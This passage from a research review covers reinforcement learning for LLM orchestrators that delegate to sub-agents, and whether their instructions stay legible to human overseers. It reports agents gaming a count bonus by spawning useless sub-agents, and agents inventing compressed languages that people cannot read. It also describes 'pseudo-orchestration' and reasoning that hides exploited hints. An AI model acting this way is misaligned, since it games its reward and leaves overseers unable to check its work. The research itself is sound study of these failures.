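Zhang also describes a more basic difficulty in learning when to delegate. We can't measure the benefit of delegating by comparing runs with and without it, because the orchestrator may delegate more on harder tasks. We would have to compare both choices from the same starting point, but an ordinary run includes only one of them.

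In *E³-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) therefore make a decision again with the same history and rerun everything that follows. A decision earns more reward when more of its reruns succeed, and the formula accounts for the small number of reruns, so one success out of one earns 0.83 and four out of four earn 0.996. Decisions that share a history are also compared on cost, which penalizes wasted sub-agents. The trained orchestrator beat the strongest comparison systems by 0.7 to 3.8 points on seven benchmarks. The same procedure could test whether a subgoal affects the outcome.

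*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much time parallel work saves. Orchestrators could not use tools or answer by themselves, which rules out serial collapse. Of the ten models, K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but it saved no more time than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. K2.5 averaged 32.8 across eight kinds of task, compared with 50.5 for the best orchestrator, GPT-5.4.

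K2.5 may still use extra sub-agents because a bonus rewarded this early in its training. Removing the bonus would not by itself discourage sub-agents that carry no penalty. Another possible explanation is that SwarmBench runs its orchestrators in a different framework from the one Moonshot used for training. A version of K2.5 trained without the bonus would help separate the two explanations.

### The same model at every level

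*Recursive Agent Optimization* (Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) trains every instance of the model instead of only the orchestrator. Each sub-agent is a new copy of the same model and can start its own sub-agents, so a run forms a tree. The model works by writing short Python programs, in which it starts a sub-agent by calling a function with a description of the goal. It can launch several sub-agents at once or wait for one to answer before starting the next.

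Each instance in the tree, or *node*, earns

R = s + λ · (1/|C|) Σ_{c∈C} s_c

Here s is the node's success on its own task, from 0 to 1. C is the set of sub-agents the node started directly, called its *children*, and s_c is the success of child c. The second term is a bonus for delegating and is zero for a node without children. A program checks each success where it can, and otherwise a language model judges it. As in Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding, a sub-agent that completes its assignment gets its reward even if the whole attempt fails.

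The bonus depends on the children's success rate. Gandhi and colleagues compared it with a bonus that depends on the number of successful children, using λ = 0.4 for both. The table gives the rewards for some simple cases.

| Node | Rate bonus | Count bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Solves its task alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Solves it, with one trivial successful child | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Solves it, with 20 trivial successful children | 1.4 | 9.0 |
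| Fails, with 20 trivial successful children | 0.4 | 8.0 |

Under the count bonus, a node can earn eight times as much reward by failing its task as by solving it alone. In the experiment, agents trained with this bonus launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Each training step took longer, and the success rate fell sharply after 40 steps. Training with the rate bonus stayed stable.

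The rate bonus still rewards some unnecessary delegation. A node that could finish alone gains 0.4 by giving one child a trivial task, so the bonus discourages handing out many such tasks but not handing out one. Gandhi and colleagues recommend the bonus only when a model rarely delegates at first. They set λ to zero in two of their three main experiments, and in both the agent learned to delegate without the bonus.

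One of them uses TextCraft-Synth, in which an agent must craft an item whose ingredients may themselves need crafting. The game resembles Minecraft, but a program generates the items and recipes, so the model can't rely on guides in its training data. The agents trained only on medium tasks, which need four to six levels of crafting, while hard tasks need seven to nine.

Language models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the *context window*, is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The table shows success rates with a window of 8,000 tokens, and with a larger window of 40,000 tokens in training and 256,000 in testing.

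| Tasks | Single, 8K | Recursive, 8K | Single, larger | Recursive, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Medium | 0.17 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Hard | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| All | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.96 |

The single agent filled the small context window before it could finish some tasks. The recursive agent performed almost as well with the small window as with the larger one, because each sub-agent starts with an empty window. But the recursive agent was still far better on hard tasks with the larger window, which was big enough for every task. Gandhi and colleagues attribute its faster learning to rewards for subtasks and practice on easier subtasks, neither of which the single agent had. Researchers could test how much of the advantage depends on delegating by training a single agent on the subtasks that the recursive agent creates, much as Nachum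 and colleagues trained a flat agent on HIRO's experience.

A further experiment supports the idea that rewards for subtasks matter. In one version, sub-agents earned reward for their own subtasks, and in the other they received the reward of the *root*, the instance that gets the original task. Gandhi and colleagues also tried weighting each level of the tree equally, because the many sub-agents at deeper levels can otherwise dominate training. These are the success rates after 100 training steps.

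| What sub-agents earn reward for | Levels weighted equally | No weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Their own subtask | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| The root's success | 0.79 | 0.61 |

The recursive agent also delegated more deeply on harder tasks. Although training allowed at most six levels of delegation, the agent used up to ten on hard tasks. To answer questions about very long documents, it almost always split the document once and gave each piece to a sub-agent. On web research questions, it averaged 2.9 levels when a single agent could also answer the question and 4 when only the recursive agent answered it.

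This is some evidence that the decomposition in TextCraft-Synth follows the structure of the task. But each recipe lists its ingredients, so an agent that looks one up gets a ready-made list of named subtasks. The agent learns whether to delegate "craft the planks" and how much help to request, but it doesn't have to discover that crafting planks is a sensible subtask. The depths also come only from successful runs. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that most of their subtasks resemble smaller versions of the original task, whereas real work often requires different kinds, such as searching, checking and debugging.

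Whether delegation saves time depends on the task. On hard crafting tasks that both agents solved, the recursive agent took more steps than the single agent (694 compared with 252) but finished in 73 seconds instead of 180, because most of its sub-agents worked at the same time. On the web research questions, each search depended on the one before, so only 1.6% of sub-agents ran in parallel. The recursive agent was 18 times slower on these questions, though it answered 40% of them correctly, compared with the single agent's 24%.

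### Solving subtasks and choosing them

Lyu and colleagues point out that a reward for solving subtasks does not measure whether they were the right subtasks to create. For example, an agent that needs planks might ask one sub-agent to make them and another to make a ladder that the agent will never use. If both sub-agents succeed, both earn full reward. Lyu and colleagues' method, SERA, trains one model to solve, judge and choose subtasks, with a separate reward for each role.

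Before each sub-agent starts, the model writes a *rubric* for its subtask, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. The rubric can't change afterwards, so the model can't adjust it to fit what the sub-agent does. When the sub-agent finishes, another copy of the model marks its work on each criterion. The score is the weighted average of these marks, or zero if the sub-agent didn't complete the subtask. For example, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, marks of 1, 1 and 0.5 give a score of 0.9.

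A model that writes and applies its own criteria could learn to write easy ones. SERA therefore trains rubric-writing against an outside check. It makes several attempts at the same subtask from the same saved state, and a program or another language model marks each as a success or a failure. The rubric should score each success above each failure by at least a margin δ, and for every such pair the model loses

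max(0, δ − s_success + s_failure)

With a margin of 0.2, a success that scores 0.8 and a failure that scores 0.7 give a loss of 0.1. Lyu and colleagues also tried adding a reward for rubrics that spread scores widely, regardless of the true outcomes. This reward lowered average success on TextCraft-Synth from 74.8% to 65.8%.

A rubric gives each subtask a written condition for success, and so helps to ground it. But a perfect rubric for the ladder would still award full marks for a useless ladder. SERA's reward for choosing subtasks is separate, and applies only to the words that state the delegated goal:

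r_leaf = R · |L(e)| / |L(T)|

R is success on the whole task. L(T) is the set of *leaves* in the tree, which are the sub-agents that delegate nothing further, and L(e) is the set of leaves that descend from delegation e. If a successful tree has eight leaves, a delegation gets a reward of 0.75 if six of them descend from it and 0.125 if only one does. If the task fails, every delegation gets zero.

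The formula gives little credit for delegating trivial tasks, but it measures how much work is delegated rather than how well the agent divided it. A root that hands the entire task to one sub-agent gets a coverage of 1, because every leaf descends from that delegation. A leaf that produces a useless ladder in a successful tree also counts as much as any other leaf. Lyu and colleagues suggest weighting leaves by importance in future work.

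The second test environment, TextWorld-Sync, has tasks in which agents share resources or depend on one another's results. The table gives average success in both environments.

| Training | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive Agent Optimization | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| The same, with leaf coverage | 68.9% | 51.3% |
| Scores from untrained rubrics | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Scores from trained rubrics | 74.8% | 60.3% |
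| Trained rubrics and leaf coverage (SERA) | 74.3% | 65.1% |

SERA beat Recursive Agent Optimization by 5.4 and 13.1 percentage points. Most of the gain came from training the rubrics. Leaf coverage added nothing in TextCraft-Synth, where subtasks are nearly independent, but it added almost 5 points in TextWorld-Sync. On the hardest TextWorld-Sync tasks, it raised success from 5% to 23%. Without rubric scores, leaf coverage had almost no effect in either environment.

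Rewarding the choice of subtasks separately therefore seems to help when the subtasks depend on one another, though the evidence comes from one small model and two artificial environments. The results are also success rates for whole tasks, so they don't directly show that the agent chose better subtasks. In TextCraft-Synth, researchers could check this by counting how many delegated items appear in the target's recipe tree.

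### Learning decomposition from examples

Sandlund (October 2026) had much less success with reinforcement learning in *Trained Agentic Context Management*. A model had to answer questions about documents too long for its 8,000-token context window. It had only two tools, one for reading a chosen stretch of the document and one for starting a copy of itself with any instruction.

Models with no training on these tools used them badly. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, a successor to Moonshot's trained orchestrator, delegated only sporadically. They sometimes tried to read the whole document at once, even when it exceeded their limit, or passed the original question to sub-agents unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned parts of the document to sub-agents, but it built enormous trees of them, cost $300 to run on a test of 100 questions, and still overcounted.

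One of Sandlund's training questions shows that good delegation can require asking sub-agents a different question from the original. It asks how many sections of a document have more sentences with a proper noun than without. Suppose section 4 is split between two sub-agents. The first half has three sentences with a proper noun and one without, and the second half has one with and four without. If each sub-agent answers the original question for its own half, one counts section 4 and the other doesn't, and no rule for combining those answers is reliable. The sub-agents need to return both counts for each section, so that the parent can add them up and find that section 4 has four sentences with a proper noun and five without.

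Sandlund argues that reinforcement learning at a modest scale is unlikely to find such decompositions, because models rarely sample them. A high enough reward could make a rare decomposition common, but only if the model samples it.

Sandlund therefore fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on worked examples generated with help from stronger models. For questions where order doesn't matter, each agent splits its part of the document in half until the pieces are small enough to read. Where order matters, each agent reads one stretch, updates a running record and passes the rest on. Another technique handles items that span a boundary.

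The fine-tuned model did about as well on long documents as GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed but which could fit each document in its million-token context window. On OOLONG-synth, a test of classifying and counting many items, the fine-tuned model scored 0.561 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.539 on documents of 80,000 tokens. On documents of 160,000 tokens, the fine-tuned model scored 0.464 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.556. These differences are uncertain because the test had only 30 questions per length. The fine-tuned model had trained on documents of at most 14,000 tokens, so its scores on much longer ones suggest that it had learned a procedure it could repeat.

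Sandlund trained the model on examples, then added reinforcement learning with a language model judging the sub-agents' work. Results varied a lot, and the model drifted towards simpler strategies that did worse. Sandlund suspects that the method needs more computing power and a better way to compare sub-agents' attempts, so these results are not evidence that it can't work.

In November, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) reported in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that reinforcement learning readily finds useful decompositions. Their main system keeps the document in a variable. A root model writes code that splits the document, sends the pieces to sub-agents and combines their answers. Reinforcement learning trains only the root model and gives it no bonus for delegating. After training on short documents, the system handled documents up to 64 times as long.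 Some of what it learned also carried over to other subjects. For example, training to find texts with a similar writing style helped it find similar mathematics problems.

The difference in tools could explain much of the disagreement. A loop that applies the same operation to every piece of a long input is one of the most common patterns in programming, so a model that writes code will try it early. Sandlund also notes that this kind of system benefits from a model's coding experience, while his two tools don't. When Zhang and colleagues trained a more conventional coding agent that started sub-agents without writing code to do so, the agent often learned to read a fixed part of the document or write out long lists by hand. Both strategies work on short documents but fail on longer ones.

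Pretraining therefore seems to affect which decompositions reinforcement learning can find, as well as which it selects among equally good ones. But the two studies used different models and tasks. A better test would give one model both sets of tools and count how often it tries a workable decomposition before any reinforcement learning.

Training on examples first is a common solution. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to delegate by imitating selected runs of a much larger model. *Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trained an orchestrator on 61,201 successful runs by a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning on problems the stronger model had failed to solve. As with policy sketches, much of the decomposition then comes from the examples.

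### How far the comparison with option collapse holds

Serial collapse resembles the form of option collapse in which one option does everything, and it may have a similar cause. An orchestrator that delegates badly at first could receive less reward when it delegates, so it would delegate less often and never get better at it. Kamat and Precup suggest that this happens to neglected options.

An agent that collapses to one option in the four-rooms grid may lose no return, but a language model with a limited context window can lose nearly all of it if it doesn't delegate. The single agent with 8,000 tokens of context solved none of the hard crafting tasks. *SearchSwarm* (2026) compares the context window to the limits on a person's attention, which are one reason people delegate.

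The limit makes the reward itself favour dividing the work, which gives delegation a function that options lacked in that maze. The hypothetical option that can't sense which room it is in has the same effect. Gandhi and colleagues saw this in their experiment with long documents. Between about steps 40 and 80 of training, the root began printing the whole document into its own window, which overflowed. The agent soon went back to splitting the document.

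But the size of the window only limits how large a piece can be. It doesn't determine where each piece should start and end. A person would divide the document between records, but Sandlund's agents read up to a position that may fall in the middle of a record. They then have to keep reading, 200 tokens at a time, until that record is complete.

A model may do best to complete a task alone when the task fits comfortably in one context window. Cui and colleagues' orchestrator answers simple questions directly, which they count as an advantage because it saves money. A low delegation rate therefore isn't enough to diagnose serial collapse. *MS-Eval* (2026) separates the two cases by labelling in advance which tasks need sub-agents, then measuring how often a model fails to delegate when it should and how often it delegates when it shouldn't.

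Spurious parallelism has a different cause from option collapse. Option-critic's options shrink or take over under the task's reward alone, whereas an orchestrator has little reason to start useless sub-agents unless it is rewarded for starting them. In Gandhi and colleagues' comparison, replacing the count bonus with the rate bonus was enough to stop the runaway spawning. Hyun and colleagues' result in Seaquest is more similar to spurious parallelism. They rewarded differences between options, but one option still chose every action. In both cases, the agent increased the quantity that was rewarded without dividing the task any better.

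In the third form of option collapse, options become copies of one another. Gandhi and colleagues' sub-agents are copies of one model from the start and differ only in what their parent sends them, so the equivalent failure is for the parent to send the same thing every time. Sandlund's untrained models did this when they passed on the original question. Testing for this failure requires comparing the sub-agents' instructions, because counting sub-agents would not detect it.

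A sub-agent normally keeps control until it returns an answer or reaches a limit, whereas option-critic's options can shrink to a single step. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no method that explicitly trains the decision of when to stop. The subgoals in Peng and colleagues' HiPER can shrink as options do, because the model can replace them at every turn.

When a sub-agent stops, the orchestrator has only its report, whereas the upper level can observe the state an option has reached. In an example from *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator sends a sub-agent to the World Bank's website for a figure on economic growth, but the site blocks it. The orchestrator can't detect that the search failed unless the sub-agent mentions it. In another run, the orchestrator rejects a sub-agent's answer about a book's publication date because the orchestrator remembers a different year. Gao and colleagues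 found that combining sub-agents' results was the weakest part of orchestration overall, behind dividing the task and assigning the pieces.

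## Whether delegated subtasks stay readable and accurate under training

A person can check an orchestrator's work part by part only if its instructions are both readable and accurate. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) reports failures of both kinds in a small game. A speaker agent describes a cartoon picture, and a listener agent uses the description to pick that picture out of a pair. Both earn a reward if the choice is right.

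After reward training, one version of the speaker described a picture as "it is camping camping", with the last word repeated over and over. Another version could choose only from captions that people had written, and for one picture it chose "Mike has a hat". That sentence is readable, but it was true of both pictures the listener had to choose between, so a person could only guess. The trained listener still picked the right one. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the speaker and listener had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a darker image.

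Instructions to sub-agents could fail in the same ways. An overseer will notice gibberish, but may approve a readable instruction that misdescribes the work or its role in the answer.

### Early language drift and its remedies

Researchers use the term *language drift* for a model's gradual departure from ordinary language during training. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) observed it in *Deal or No Deal?*, where agents bargained in English over books, hats and balls. The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 conversations between people, then practised bargaining for points. When both agents kept learning during practice, their language diverged from human language.

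To limit drift from human language, Lewis and colleagues froze one of the two bargaining models and trained the other to imitate human conversations again after every four reward updates. Some drift remained. The learner's perplexity on human messages, which measures how unexpected they are to the model, rose from 5.47 to 5.86. This rise may partly reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse English.

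Later remedies had to protect the meaning of messages as well as their wording. Lee, Cho and Kiela rewarded agents in a translation game for text that a language model rated as likely (*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, 2019). This reduced drift somewhat but did not preserve the messages' meaning, so they also tied the messages to images. Lu, Singhal and colleagues repeatedly copy an agent, train the copy on reward, and then have the original imitate the copy's output (*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, 2020). Their agents drifted less and completed more tasks.

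### Reasoning that other readers can't follow

Many recent language models write out long reasoning before they answer, and training often rewards only the answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) tested how this affects the reasoning. They trained three small models on school mathematics problems, once by imitating worked solutions and once by rewarding correct answers. Other models then read part of the reasoning, without the question, and guessed which answer the trained model would give.

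For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, even when the versions compared had similar accuracy. For Qwen, the two were almost the same. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop once it had answered. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift arises when a model has to discover new behaviour. That fits their results, but they tested only three models on one set of problems.

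They also repeated each training run with five random seeds. Reward-trained copies of Llama and Gemma had more trouble reading one another's reasoning than imitation-trained copies did. The reward had not determined a single way of writing, just as it does not determine a single decomposition.

Much larger models produce stranger text. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, found by the evaluation organisation METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions." They also cite a 2025 study by Jose in which removing illegible passages from models' reasoning considerably harmed performance, so the passages were apparently useful to the models.

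In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models partial reasoning from 12 models and measured how often the weaker models reached the right answer. More accurate models tended to write less helpful reasoning (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, ranked eleventh for helpfulness, but Kimi-K2-Thinking, the third most accurate, ranked first.

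*Reasoning that Travels* (2026) also raises the possibility that a weaker model just copies an answer it finds in the text. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only the reasoning before the answer first appeared, and the rankings stayed similar.

These studies concern reasoning that a model writes for its own use. An instruction is different because another agent has to act on it.

### Messages between agents

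*GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the messages between two language-model agents whose weights stayed fixed. One agent could observe and treat a sick alien, while the other had the list of treatments. Each run had 15 rounds, and the agents had either 2,000 or 150 characters per round for their messages. Some pairs could also discuss their messages between rounds, which didn't count toward the character limit.

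The agents kept to English when they had plenty of characters and no discussion. They developed compressed languages that people could not understand when characters were scarce and they could agree on conventions through discussion. The average perplexity of their messages, measured with a model of English, rose from 320 to 1,700. A shortage of characters did not produce a new language without discussion.

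In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained the weights of agents that send each other messages. Teams of four copies of a small model had to combine numbers that each agent held privately. Every agent received the team's reward, which fell by up to a quarter as the team generated more text. By the end of training, about 80% of teams had settled on one broadcast per agent, and teams succeeded 93% of the time.

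Jha and colleagues mainly measured how many messages the agents sent and to whom, so it is unclear whether the wording drifted. Their prompt included example messages, and wording has little room to drift when an agent reports a single number. A better test would need subtasks that take several sentences to explain.

### Readable subtasks that describe the wrong work

*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) studies a strategy game in which an instructor sends orders in English and an executor controls the army. The instructor can choose only from 500 orders written by people, so every order stays readable. But joint training can change an order's meaning. The executor might then receive "create spearman" and create a swordman.

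The jointly trained pair won 65.7% of games. When the researchers replaced the instructor with one trained only to imitate people, the same executor won 48.4%. Part of that drop could come from the new instructor's weaker strategy. But an executor trained on three versions of the game won 60.7% with the same replacement instructor, which suggests that the first executor had lost some of the orders' ordinary meanings.

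In the three-version training, each version had its own instructor, but all three shared one executor. An odd meaning for an instruction can help in one version and hurt in another, so sharing the executor favors keeping the ordinary meaning. Overlapping policy sketches constrain the meaning of "get wood" in much the same way.

Even when a sub-agent follows its instruction, the instruction can mislead an overseer about how the system reached its final answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its stated sub-questions by cutting its written reasoning short or inserting mistakes, then checking whether the final answer changed. Answers depended more on the written steps when the model answered each sub-question in a separate context than when it wrote one continuous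 chain of reasoning, although accuracy was somewhat lower. This is encouraging for delegation because sub-agents also work in separate contexts, but the model had not learned to delegate through reinforcement learning.

*TRACE* (2026) reviews less encouraging findings about continuous reasoning. Models can give the same answer after someone corrupts their written steps, and reward-trained models usually don't mention the hints they exploited.

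An orchestrator could likewise assign sensible subtasks and then work out the answer itself. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SemaClaw*, say that developers often encounter "pseudo-orchestration", in which a nominal orchestrator does most of the reasoning internally instead of producing a decomposition that others can check. They do not measure how often this happens.

Researchers could test whether an orchestrator uses a sub-agent's report by replacing the report with a plausible but wrong one, rerunning the orchestrator, and checking whether its answer changes. Training methods seldom use this kind of comparison. Only one of the works that Zhang reviewed explicitly estimates the effect of an individual message this way.

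### Frozen sub-agents as an anchor

Moonshot froze its sub-agents partly to keep training stable, but freezing may also keep the orchestrator's instructions in ordinary language. A frozen sub-agent can't learn a private meaning for "check the figures". If the orchestrator and sub-agents train together, they can both shift to a new meaning without losing reward. For language-model orchestrators, this is an inference, not an established result. A simple model from Jacob and colleagues helps explain how such a shift could happen.

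An instructor sees one of two shapes and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor then presses a button. Let I be the probability that the instructor names the correct button, and E the probability that the executor presses the button named. The pair succeeds if both use the words normally or both reverse them:

success = I·E + (1 − I)(1 − E)

The pair always succeeds if I and E are both 1 or both 0, so English earns no more reward than the reversed meanings. Training raises I when E is above ½ and raises E when I is above ½. Jacob and colleagues prove that if I + E starts below 1, joint training ends with the meanings reversed. If I starts at 0.3 and E at 0.6, for example, the executor mostly understands English at first, but it adapts to the instructor's mistakes until "push red" means blue.

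Now suppose the executor stays frozen at 0.6. Because E is above ½, training raises I to 1, so the instructor learns to use the words normally. The pair then succeeds only 60% of the time, but training the executor from that point would teach it to follow English perfectly.

The order matters in this example because an executor trained first, with the instructor fixed at 0.3, would learn the reversed meanings. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains its executor first, using plans from a frozen planner, then freezes the executor and trains the planner. A pretrained planner probably starts well above ½, in which case either order would preserve English in this model.

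Lazaridou and colleagues tested the effect of freezing the listener in their picture game. They trained four kinds of speaker, first with a listener that learned alongside them and then with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions. The table shows how often people picked the right picture from the speaker's description.

| Speaker | Learning listener | Frozen listener |
|---|---|---|
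| Caption writer fine-tuned on reward, with a KL penalty | 69% | 75% |
| Caption writer trained on captions and reward together | 71% | 68% |
| Picks from generated captions using a learned score | 81% | 86% |
| Picks from generated captions by predicting the listener's choice | 86% | 87% |

Freezing slightly helped three of the four speakers. The middle column is based on 400 human judgements per speaker, so the smallest differences could easily be due to chance.

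A further experiment gives clearer evidence that joint training can shift meanings. The speaker again chose from captions written by people. When training changed only how the speaker chose, people picked the right picture 92% of the time and the trained listener did so 88% of the time. When training also changed both agents' image-processing networks, people's success rate fell to 88% and the listener's rose to 96%.

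The frozen sub-agent also has to be a good stand-in for a person. Sullivan and Koller cite work that used prompts alone to compress text into a form models could still use but people couldn't read. The agents studied by Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also had fixed weights, and they abandoned English because they could agree on conventions and remember them.

Researchers could test the argument for delegation by training two orchestrators from the same model on the same tasks, one with frozen sub-agents and one with sub-agents that also learn. They would compare versions with equal success rates by giving their instructions to untouched copies of the original model and asking people to predict what a sub-agent would do with each instruction. If joint training caused private meanings, the jointly trained orchestrator's instructions would work well with its own sub-agents but less well with the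 untouched copies, and people would predict the sub-agents' behavior less accurately.

### Why reward might keep instructions clear

There is a good argument that reward itself favours clear instructions, because sub-agents usually start with an empty context and can't fill gaps from an earlier conversation. In *AOrchestra* (2026), by Ruan, Xu and colleagues, the orchestrator gives a sub-agent only selected background and an instruction that includes the criteria for success. A vague instruction would probably make the sub-agent fail and so reduce the orchestrator's reward. However, Ruan and colleagues trained their orchestrator by imitation, so their results do not test whether reward has this effect.

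An empty context also removes the shared history that agents needed to invent a language in Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' experiment. But an orchestrator could supply that history. In the same experiment, newcomers learned an existing language just by reading earlier messages and the actions that followed, and so did weaker models that had failed to invent one.

Joint training weakens the argument further, because the weights can store a private convention that each sub-agent follows even though its context starts empty. This could happen especially easily in a system like Gandhi and colleagues', where the same weights write and follow the instructions. Reward would still favour instructions that the sub-agent can follow, but a person may not understand them. Training on many different tasks might help, as it did in the strategy game.

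### The cost of legibility

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. According to Sullivan and Koller, penalizing this mixing made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance. They also prove that any fixed limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach.

The proof is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it may seem. Sullivan and Koller define drift as the KL divergence between human language and the model's output, including its final answer, so a model that becomes more certain of the correct answer can count as drifting even if it writes the same reasoning. They argue that the reasoning's meaning has changed in that case, but the theorem doesn't show that accurate models must write unreadable reasoning. They have not yet tested the theorem experimentally.

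Some methods reward legibility directly. Roytburg and colleagues describe one, the prover–verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues (2024), which trains a weak model to reject a stronger model's wrong solutions and trains the stronger model to write correct solutions that the weak model accepts. This training made solutions easier for people to check, but it improved accuracy less than training for correctness alone.

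Other protections can improve performance, depending on who reads the messages. In the picture game, a KL penalty lowered a fine-tuned speaker's success with its own listener from 82% to 79% but raised its success with people from 62% to 69%. In the strategy game, training on several versions raised the win rate in three of the four tested versions and lowered it slightly in the fourth.

The effect of freezing sub-agents on performance also varies. *Planner Matters!* (2026) compared training only a planner, with a frozen actor, against training one set of weights for both roles. Planner-only training did better on two of four kinds of task, with success rates of 68.3% against 48.8% and 28.9% against 13.3%. The methods tied on a third, and joint training did better on the fourth, with 42.9% against 38.1%. In *PilotRL* (2025), by contrast, a separately trained planner and executor did 5.63%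 worse than a single model trained for both roles. That executor was also trained, so the result doesn't directly measure the effect of freezing.
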